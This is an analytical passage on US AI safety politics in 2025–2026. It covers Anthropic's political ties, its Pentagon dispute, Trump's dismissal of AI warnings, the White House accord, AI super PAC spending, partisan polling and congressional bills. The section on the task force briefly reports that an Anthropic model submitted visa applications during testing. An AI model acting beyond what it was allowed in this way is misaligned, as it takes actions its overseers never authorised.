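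The effects of Biden's sponsorship are also hard to separate from those of the order's content, because he chose the content. A Democratic president with civil rights groups in his coalition was likely to include an equity section, and that choice may have lost him more Republicans than his name did. A survey experiment could test this by showing Republicans the developer reporting rules in four versions, with and without the equity provisions and with and without Biden's name. The results would show whether his name and the provisions each lower support on their own. But voters' reactions might not explain those of Cruz and Sacks, who knew the policies in detail and had other reasons to oppose them.

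## Anthropic, AI donors and the Trump administration

After Joe Biden left office, no national politician was closely identified with AI safety policy. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, partly filled that gap. The company makes the Claude models and has lobbied for rules on frontier developers, including itself. By September 2026, Donald Trump was attacking its chief executive, Dario Amodei, by name while dismissing calls for regulation.

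People can associate a company with a party based on whom it hires, how its founders vote and where its money goes. They may also suspect that it will profit from the rules it asks for, a suspicion politicians mostly avoid. So a Republican might oppose an audit law that Anthropic supports because she sees Anthropic as a Democratic company, or because she thinks it wants to burden its competitors. A Democrat could easily share the suspicion about competitors.

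### Anthropic's ties to both parties

Critics who call Anthropic a Democratic company have some evidence. In 2025 it hired Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of Biden's AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology for Biden's National Security Council. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, became an adviser to the company. Dustin Moskovitz, the Democratic donor behind Open Philanthropy, was an early investor. Before the 2024 election, Amodei urged friends on Facebook to vote for Kamala Harris and compared Trump to a feudal warlord.

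Anthropic also has Republican ties. In February 2026 it appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board. Amodei had publicly praised Trump's July 2025 AI plan and said in an October 2025 statement that the company and the administration agreed on key areas of AI policy, according to MEXC's *CEO Anthropic membantah 'klaim tidak akurat' dari czar AI Trump David Sacks*.

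Former Biden officials were an obvious choice for a company that wanted people with recent government experience of AI. Such hires can't fully explain the hostility of Trump's allies toward Anthropic. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had worked in Bill Clinton's White House, but Trump's allies attacked OpenAI less often. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a political group supporting Trump. OpenAI was also slower to back state AI laws. Anthropic endorsed a California law in 2025, while OpenAI endorsed four pending California bills in September 2026.

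### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known case against Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic account on a partisan site, traces it to a podcast in May 2025. Sacks said there that losing control of AI and losing jobs to it were legitimate worries, but that Amodei exaggerated them to get headlines and had an agenda. In October, after Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fears, Sacks accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, took this to mean that talk of AI safety was one company's commercial tactic.

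Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Suppose every AI developer had to pay for a $5 million audit. The audit would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that brings in $5 billion, but half at one that brings in $10 million. The large company might therefore welcome it. *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026), from Malone News, a blog critical of the AI companies, compares them to Chicago's big meatpackers, which supported federal inspection in 1906 and got taxpayers to pay for it.

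Amodei answered that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. He said he preferred one federal standard to separate state laws. Clark said Anthropic had supported a state law because the federal government had failed to "get its act together", according to eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*.

The charge is weak for the laws most often discussed. The California law that Anthropic endorsed in 2025 and the FRONTIER Act both apply to developers of the largest models, so a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would escape their main duties. The charge is more plausible for a rule that makes every frontier developer wait for permission to release a model, since delays can protect whoever is ahead. In August 2026, Sacks attacked proposals for a regulator with that power as a "DMV for AI", after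 the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He had his own interest as an investor in start-ups, though that doesn't make his criticism wrong.

Sacks also connected his accusation about Anthropic's commercial motives to party politics. When Reid Hoffman, an Anthropic investor and prominent Democratic donor, defended the company, Sacks replied that its real aim was to bring in "woke AI" through Democratic states such as California. He also described Hoffman as a leading funder of attacks on Trump. Hoffman's support probably made it easier for Republicans to see Anthropic as aligned with Democrats.

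### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's own rules had already irritated the administration. In 2025 the company declined requests from contractors working with the FBI and the Secret Service because it did not allow Claude to be used for domestic surveillance. A much larger dispute began in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February Anthropic refused Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's demand to drop them, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026).

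Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told federal agencies to stop using its products. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic lost its military contracts, and other defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic says this cost it billions of dollars in business.

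The Pentagon had made two designations under different laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that one violated the First Amendment because the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. It found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude's restrictions were a security risk, and rejected the claim of retaliation. The judges therefore disagreed about whether the government objected to the company's terms or was punishing it for its views. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October.

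The government did not always treat Anthropic as an enemy, however. The military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC. By May, the White House was preparing guidance to let agencies get around the designation and use Anthropic's newest models (Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026)). In June, a source told Axios that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth (*Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026)).

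People could take either side in this dispute without taking a position on AI safety law. A senator could support outside audits and still think a military supplier should not choose how the armed forces use its product. But the dispute led Trump's supporters to see Anthropic as an opponent, a few months before its chief executive made his largest request for government action.

### Trump's own order on testing

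The administration was also worried about what new models could do. Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company withheld from general release, was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Such abilities were one reason for the order on voluntary testing that Trump postponed in May. An official quoted in The Daily Beast's *Rift emerges inside White House over AI regulation* said all the companies had agreed to take part.

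An official quoted by TechCentral.ie said that within the administration, Sacks wanted a hands-off approach, Hegseth wanted to go further, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was trying to protect the government without upsetting the industry. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that even officials who supported testing had backed away from requiring government approval before release.

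In June, Trump signed an order on AI oversight after all, with a voluntary review of advanced models. By early September the White House had finished but not published a framework for reviewing some frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026). The administration had therefore accepted one of the main ideas in AI safety policy, but only in voluntary form. When it saw a danger in June, it also imposed export controls on Anthropic's models.

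This order makes it harder to argue that Republicans rejected testing simply because Biden or Anthropic wanted it, since Trump himself adopted a weaker version. But he publicized it far less than the later attacks on AI warnings, so many voters probably never heard about it.

### September 2026

On 8 September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation and warned that AI could kill everyone within the decade. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation the next day. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the idea, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

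Trump responded the next day in Ireland and blamed "a lot of negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would never happen (Basu, *Washington's AI paralysis*, 2026). On 14 September he wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART" president and that his administration had already stopped Amodei from doing bad things (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

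In other posts that day, which RedState's *Trump* (2026) reproduces in full, Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX", like the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links with Russia. He said the people warning about AI were the same people who had warned about climate change. He also blamed the "AI Hoax" on the "Radical Left Dumocrats", according to the Los Angeles Times opinion column *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning*.

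These posts told Republicans that Democrats were behind the warnings about AI and that their own leader rejected them. In the trade experiment described earlier, opposition from people's own party was the most damaging cue. The comparison with climate change also gave Republicans a familiar way to think about a new issue. But it was a poor description of the people giving the warnings. Musk had supported Trump in 2024 and had spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections. Trump's charge had some surface plausibility because Democrats had also taken up the issue, and Barack Obama was privately urging them to make it a priority.

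Vice President JD Vance agreed with Trump only in part. On 14 September he said that AI obviously carried risks, but that companies "begging the government to regulate them" looked like a "Trojan horse". Later that week he told AI companies that if they were creating Frankenstein's monster, they should stop rather than ask the government for rules. Antena 3's *Dacă tot creați monstrul lui Frankenstein, opriți-vă*, which draws on the Guardian, points out that Vance treated the danger as possibly real, whereas Trump had called it a hoax.

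Sacks, by then an outside adviser, stayed closer to Trump's position. On 16 September he blamed public fear of AI on a "fear-mongering playbook" and said new regulation was unnecessary because developers would be liable if their products caused harm (Mint, *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by fear-mongering playbook*). He also suggested that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). House Speaker Mike Johnson tried to soften the president's words, saying Trump had meant only that the claim "you're all going to be dead in 10 years" was a hoax.

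Other Republicans did not follow. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, told a conference that week that slowing down was neither dangerous nor un-American. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was investigating whether AI threatened human survival. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how both men had already opposed the administration on AI in 2025, when they fought the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Because they had a public position to defend, they could less easily take Trump's word than a Republican with no settled view.

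Bannon also told his audience not to believe anything the heads of AI companies said. He wanted restraint on AI but distrusted the companies asking for it, which suggests that a Republican's view of the policy need not depend on Anthropic's reputation. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Rogers was an ally of Trump but was running in a closely divided state, so he may also have been responding to voters.

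An executive who asks for limits on his own industry can be persuasive because he seems to be speaking against his interests. Trump treated such requests as a reason for doubt, asking when industry leaders had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. Sacks and Vance had already given Republicans an explanation, that the rules would help the companies more than hurt them.

### The accord and the task force

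On 29 September, two weeks after calling the warnings a hoax, Trump signed a White House accord with leading AI companies, including Anthropic, that covered several things safety advocates had wanted. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities, set up internal safety teams, work with independent auditors and create an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump called the accord morally binding and praised self-regulation.

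On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Bessent (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to the State Department's account in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). By mid-October the task force had a 120-day timetable and had told AI companies to report incidents, warning them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

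By early December, the task force had met the companies to discuss how to carry out the accord. The companies promised to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and they want the independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

By the end of the autumn, outside audits and incident reporting were therefore among Trump's own policies, though neither was based on a new statute. Republicans in Congress could defend supporting a law by arguing that it would merely make the president's accord permanent. They could equally argue that the accord makes a law unnecessary. The experiment by Barber and Pope suggests that many Republican voters would follow Trump in either direction, so the prospects for a law depend heavily on which argument he makes in 2027.

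### The administration's own case

The administration's main argument is that the United States is in a race with China. Trump sums it up as "Whoever wins AI, wins". If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the most powerful systems may serve an authoritarian government. Even the critical Los Angeles Times column calls this a fair point. At the UN on 23 September, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected any "globalist scheme of control" and said each country should make its own rules, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

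Officials also expect AI to bring enormous economic growth. Trump has said AI will be bigger than oil or the internet. The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) reported that the economy already depended heavily on AI investment in September, and that shares slipped on the first trading day after Amodei's essay.

Both arguments are stronger against a general slowdown than against audits or incident reporting, which need not delay a model by much. Participants in the September debate often conflated these proposals. Amodei was asking companies to improve their models more slowly, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let them move as fast as they liked if they reported incidents and let auditors in.

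The third argument is that companies asking for regulation don't deserve trust. Sacks said that if OpenAI and Anthropic thought the industry was moving too fast, they could slow down without anyone's permission. Amodei's essay called for coordination because a company that slows down alone can lose its place to a rival. But coordination between competitors can break antitrust law, and Sacks accused the companies of wanting an exemption so they could form a cartel. He also questioned the independence of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. Ракурс's *Розробники ШІ просять уряд про жорсткіше регулювання* (2026) reports both criticisms.

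People with no reason to help Trump share some of this distrust. Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set their own safety rules (PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026)). Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future called the executives "self-interested billionaires" in Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* and concluded that the government should regulate them strictly. Distrust of the companies can therefore lead to stricter rules as easily as to no rules.

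The administration also says it already has the powers it needs. Kratsios pointed to its testing work with frontier developers and to existing law enforcement tools. The claim is partly true, as the export controls showed, but officials used those powers against one company at a time and at their own discretion. Under a law, every developer would know in advance what it had to do.

Trump's officials would probably have resisted compulsory rules even if Anthropic had not been involved. In May, Sacks opposed the voluntary order written by Trump's own White House, and the administration's arguments about China and growth apply no matter who supports a rule. But Anthropic's reputation made it easier to present a policy disagreement as a fight with a left-wing company. Congress has not voted on compulsory audits or incident reporting, so it is unknown how many Republican legislators this has influenced.

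### Two networks of super PACs

Money from AI companies and investors also gave voters a reason to connect AI policy with particular donors. Two networks of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. The figures in the table come from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit shortly after the vote, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

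| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stronger safeguards | Light federal rules that override state laws |
| Prominent backers | Anthropic, Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman |
| Spending | Over $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates who won | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%) |

The spending figures are uncertain. The writer Molly White tracked $79 million of AI super PAC spending on House and Senate seats, well below the $117 million in the table. The larger figure may include state races and other costs.

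Anthropic's role in Public First is also less direct than it sounds. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to the network but barred it from spending the money on elections. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PACs, less than 2% of what Public First says it spent. The restriction doesn't fully separate Anthropic from the campaigning, because its gift may free up other donors' money for elections. But it is misleading to tell voters that Anthropic paid for a $63 million campaign.

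Each network has one arm for Republican candidates and another for Democrats. Leading the Future supports Republicans through American Mission and Democrats through Think Big. Voters who see an advertisement learn only the arm's name, so a Republican candidate can benefit from the money without appearing to share a sponsor with Democrats. Each arm can also choose messages that suit its party and leave out AI. This structure helps a network gain allies in both parties, but it doesn't persuade either party's voters that AI safety is a shared cause.

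The largest fight was within one party, in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Think Big attacked Bores over his former employer, the software company Palantir, and its work for immigration enforcement, although a Palantir co-founder had donated to Leading the Future. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

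Leading the Future therefore defeated a well-known advocate but did not elect an opponent of his cause. The contest also hurt its standing with donors. Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million that year after OpenAI employees protested. The network has a Democratic arm, but its only named Democratic funder, Ron Conway, said in October that he would not give again.

### What win rates leave out

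Leading the Future won a larger share of its races than Public First, largely because it picked easier ones. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. According to Sledge, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending on candidates had gone to contested general election races by late October.

A candidate's victory shows a donor's influence only if the candidate would otherwise have lost. Suppose a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 30% chance. It can expect about 41 victories (38.8 plus 2.4) even if its money changes nothing. Leading the Future's actual total is also 41, though the chances in this example are invented. Measuring its influence would require estimating how much its spending raised each candidate's chances, which can't be done by counting winners.

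Leading the Future spent more than $4 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost in a state that normally votes Republican. Her defeat doesn't prove that AI money hurt her, since Republicans did badly across the country. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost.

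Winning candidates may not do what their donors want, either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. Campaign spending can also influence legislators in other races. A legislator who saw $8 million spent on defeating Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and that decision would not show up in election results. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, thinks legislators now fear their voters more than AI donors, but he works for a group that favours regulation.

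Leading the Future's allies need only 41 senators to block an AI safety bill, while Public First needs 60 to get one through the Senate. The best-known winners it backed, state legislators Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, are both Democrats going to the House, where their party will have a majority. They may help write a bill, but they can't supply the Republican votes it needs in the Senate.

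## How voters and lawmakers of each party have moved since 2025

Republican senators risk less by voting for an AI safety law if their own voters want one. In 2026 polls, most Republican voters wanted more government control of AI, though their majorities were usually smaller than Democrats'.

The pollsters behind these results have different interests. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports on surveys by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan institute that takes no position on policy. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, covers the AP-NORC poll, which the news agency runs with a research organisation at the University of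 Chicago. Reuters, another news agency, uses the commercial pollster Ipsos. Unlike the others, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) campaigns for stricter AI rules, which is a reason to read the questions in its *AI Toplines* (2026) closely.

The table shows one result from each survey, with quotation marks around the pollster's own words.

| Dates | Pollster and sample | Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap |
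|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–15 June 2025 | Pew, 5,023 adults | "More concerned than excited" about AI's growing use in daily life | 50% | 51% | 1 |
| 17 February–20 March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 1,330 adults | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 53% | 77% | 24 |
| 10–11 June 2026 | AIPI, 1,007 likely voters | Prefer "a formal review process" before wide release to light-touch oversight | 64% | 76% | 12 |
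| 16 June–19 July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 1,320 adults | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 58% | 80% | 22 |
| 24–28 September 2026 | AP-NORC, adults | AI is developing "too fast" | 54% | 76% | 22 |
| October 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos, national sample | Want stricter regulation of AI | 61% | 80% | 19 |

### Why these polls do not show a trend

The apparent growth in the partisan gap, from 1 point in June 2025 to about 20 in autumn 2026, may partly reflect differences in what the pollsters asked. Pew asked about people's feelings about AI, Annenberg about the government's record, AIPI about a particular rule and AP-NORC about the speed of AI development. A Republican can think AI is developing at about the right speed and still want the government to check new models.

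Pew and Annenberg count independents who lean towards a party as its supporters, whereas AIPI groups them with other independents. AIPI also interviewed only likely voters.

AIPI's own June poll shows how much the question matters, because the same people answered all of these questions on the same two days.

| Position | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the federal government's testing of models with AI companies | 65% | 56% | −9 |
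| Support a formal safety review that White House officials were considering | 66% | 64% | −2 |
| Support a bill protecting AI whistleblowers, with a named sponsor from each party | 70% | 68% | −2 |
| Prefer compulsory safeguards to no regulation | 77% | 82% | 5 |
| Prefer required review to voluntary review | 62% | 70% | 8 |
| Prefer formal review to light-touch oversight | 64% | 76% | 12 |
| Prefer a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation | 56% | 73% | 17 |

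The poll surveyed about 350 people from each party, so gaps of less than roughly 10 points could be due to chance. But if different pollsters had asked the first question in June and the last in September, a reader might have concluded that Democrats had overtaken Republicans by a wide margin in three months.

Republican support was nearly the same for existing testing, the White House's review and the formal review process. Democratic support rose from 56% to 64% to 76% as the questions became less closely tied to Donald Trump's administration. Democrats may have been less willing to support safety checks if they pictured Trump's officials running them. But the questions also differed in format, since the first two presented arguments for and against a single policy and the third offered a choice between two approaches. AIPI asked every respondent all three questions, so this was not an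 experiment.

Support was highest when AIPI gave people a statement and no opposing argument. For example, 84% agreed that there was a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should deal with it. Only 59% supported government testing after reading that critics thought it might slow American AI development. An advocate who cites the 84% figure as support for testing is exaggerating.

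News reports can also make a poll look more or less partisan by choosing which results to publish. *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, a USA Today story carried by the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, gave party figures only for the question about formal review, where Democrats were 12 points ahead. If it had given them for the question about existing testing instead, Republicans would have looked like the party more supportive of AI safety.

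Democratic and Republican voters disagreed less about regulating AI than about regulating business in general. In November 2025, Demand Progress, a progressive group that campaigns on technology policy, asked 2,257 likely voters which of two outcomes of business regulation worried them more, and asked a similar question about regulating AI (*National AI Toplines*, 2025). The parties were 34 points apart on business and 9 points apart on AI, where 71% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans gave the same answer. This suggests that Republican voters can distrust regulation in general and still accept rules for AI. But most of them had not yet heard party leaders argue about the issue at length.

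### When pollsters repeated a question

Pew has repeatedly asked Americans since 2021 whether they are more concerned or excited about AI, which makes it easier to see how the parties have moved. For most of that time, Republicans were more worried than Democrats. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. By June 2025, the shares were 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats.

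Trump had replaced Joe Biden in between, so Republicans may have become less concerned because their own party was in power. That explanation works less well for Democrats, whose concern had already risen by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president and before most people had strong views about who should control AI.

Trust in the government followed party more closely. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Many Democrats seem to have wanted regulation but doubted the government that would carry it out.

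The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked mostly the same people its question about government action twice in 2026. The share of Republicans who said the government had done too little rose by 5 points, and the share of Democrats rose by 3. Changes this small could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the parties were moving apart.

Opinion on data centres changed much more over the same months. Opposition to a new one nearby rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats, so a large shift in opinion about AI infrastructure need not be partisan.

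Both Annenberg surveys came before September 2026, when Trump called warnings about AI a hoax. None of these pollsters asked the same question shortly before and shortly after his statements and published the answers by party, so their polls can't measure the effect of those statements.

Reuters/Ipsos came closest to measuring change in views on regulation. In October 2026 it repeated a question from August 2025 and found the total almost unchanged. In the first survey, majorities in both parties wanted the government to regulate AI, and 68% of all respondents wanted it to do so for public safety, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). But the surveys were fourteen months apart, and the total can stay stable while the parties move in opposite directions, as happened with opinion on government surveillance between 2006 and 2013.

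Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that between September and 1–5 October, the share of Americans with a favourable view of AI rose from 42% to 46%, and the share with an unfavourable view fell from 51% to 45%. Navigator, a pollster aligned with Democrats, found in October that Republicans viewed AI more favourably than Americans overall. If Republicans also accounted for most of the change, Trump's statements may have reassured them. Without September figures by party, it is just as possible that good news about AI improved everyone's opinion.

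### What Republicans thought of Trump's record on AI

Many Republicans were unsure about Trump's handling of AI immediately after he dismissed calls for regulation. *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that 40% of Republicans approved of his handling of AI, 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure, though 77% approved of his work as president overall. Among Democrats, 86% disapproved of his handling of AI and 10% were not sure.

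The survey document does not name the pollster or the funder. Its layout and sample description closely resemble those of the AIPI and Demand Progress polls, so a group that favours regulation may have commissioned it. The approval questions were short and neutral, but without a named pollster nobody can check how respondents were chosen.

Some of the undecided Republicans had probably not heard about Trump's posts, which were only a day or two old. Others may have known about them and disagreed, but preferred not to criticise him. The survey can't distinguish between these groups. If Trump made more statements, people who hadn't heard his position might adopt it, while those who already disagreed might not.

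In the same survey, the parties differed far more over Trump's handling of AI than over whether to put safety or innovation first. Their disapproval rates for his handling of AI were 68 points apart, but 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety first. Only 28% of Republicans thought Trump did the same, while 42% thought he put innovation first. Many Republicans therefore either disagreed with what they took to be his priority or didn't know what it was.

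Earlier Fox News polls, which a Democratic and a Republican firm conducted together, found similar caution. In December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development of AI to rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Fox News, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In May 2026, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public interest first (Fox News, 2026). But "safety" and "the public interest" are easy to support in the abstract, and neither question described the drawbacks of a particular rule.

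Overall, more Americans disapproved of Trump's AI policy than approved of it. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that 57% thought he had handled AI poorly, up 7 points since March. UMass published this on 14 September, so most or all of the rise came before his best-known posts. AP-NORC found 67% disapproval later that month. In a November Reuters/Ipsos survey of registered voters, 56% disapproved and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The lower disapproval in November than in the AP-NORC poll doesn't necessarily mean Trump had won anyone back, because the two polls used different samples.

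Neither party had a clear advantage on AI, despite Trump's unpopularity. In April, 51% of voters said Democrats would handle AI better and 46% chose Republicans, a difference within the margin of error (Fox News, 2026). In an NBC News poll in March, 33% thought both parties were inadequate on AI and 24% saw little difference between them (The Washington Times, 2026). Even in late September, only about half of each party's supporters told AP-NORC that their own party was better able to deal with AI. Voters who trust neither party on an issue have less reason to follow one, so legislators still had room to write a bill together.

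### Which bills had sponsors from both parties

Congress has not voted on testing, incident reporting or audits, so the clearest evidence about individual members is which bills they sponsor. In early 2026 the bills with the most cross-party support dealt with children and personal images. The GUARD Act, introduced by the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, would ban AI companions for minors. It had five Republican sponsors, including Hawley, and eight Democratic ones, according to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*. The NO FAKES Act, introduced by the Democrat Chris Coons, targets unauthorised digital copies of people's voices and faces. It had 11 co-sponsors, six of them Republicans. Another bill, which would let people sue over sexual deepfakes, passed the Senate by unanimous consent in January.

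Bills about the most capable models attracted fewer senators. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about frontier models before deploying them. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, names no other sponsor and says the bill could even lead the government to nationalise the technology. Another Hawley–Blumenthal bill, on using copyrighted work and personal data to train AI, also had the support of Peter Welch, a Democrat.

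Hawley also sponsored a bill on reporting AI's effects on jobs, and he was the only co-sponsor of a Democratic bill on developers' liability for harm. Several bills therefore count as bipartisan because he backs them, but that doesn't show that other Republicans would vote for them. The GUARD Act is stronger evidence of wider Republican interest, since conservatives such as Tom Cotton and Mike Lee joined it. But agreeing to protect children from chatbots doesn't commit them to outside audits of frontier developers.

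According to Reason, Republican bills tended to regulate the technology itself, while Democratic bills tended to regulate its misuse. That distinction had largely disappeared by autumn, when Democrats were proposing some of the strictest rules for developers. In September the independent senator Bernie Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress had created a federal safety agency. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, planned a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Crowell & Moring name no Republican sponsor for either bill. The Republican senator John Kennedy was planning his own measure on shutting systems down, so the two parties could at least agree that developers should be able to shut down their systems.

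Members of both parties also worked together on narrower questions. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed making the companies behind AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) liable for hacking. In the House, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk", a stronger power than any in Biden's 2023 order. A Trump appointee would hold that power at first, which may make it easier for Republicans to accept and harder for Democrats.

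The party leaders had not settled on a common approach by the elections. On 16 September, McDaniel reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI. Nine days later, Nix found in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (2026) little agreement among them about what to do. Thune was negotiating with Klobuchar in the Senate, while Johnson largely followed Trump in the House. At the end of the month, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) concluded that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs.

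Democratic leaders were not united on procedure either. In October their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, did not rule out a special committee on AI. Lau and colleagues report that after the election, some Democrats in line to lead existing committees lobbied against the idea to protect their authority. Schumer had not taken a position. The dispute could delay a safety bill even if every Democrat supported its contents.

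### Preemption and state laws

Republicans disagree with one another, as well as with Democrats, about federal preemption of state AI laws. Republican senators joined Democrats in a 99–1 vote in July 2025 to keep a ban on those laws out of the budget bill, but the Trump administration kept looking for other ways to restrict them. Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 and a legislative framework in March 2026. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules could override conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these was a statute.

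A Republican can oppose federal preemption of state AI laws because he wants stricter rules, and not only because he distrusts Washington. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, is an example. He thinks Congress should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. In December he criticised the FRONTIER Act's proposed three-year override of state laws, telling an audience in Washington that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His own bill would require AI companies to publish safety plans, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew it in 2026 but plans to reintroduce it.

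Democrats want to divide power between the federal government and the states differently. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's November rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would let stricter state laws stand, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Companies would get less of the national uniformity they want and take on more federal duties, so Obernolte would be conceding on both points.

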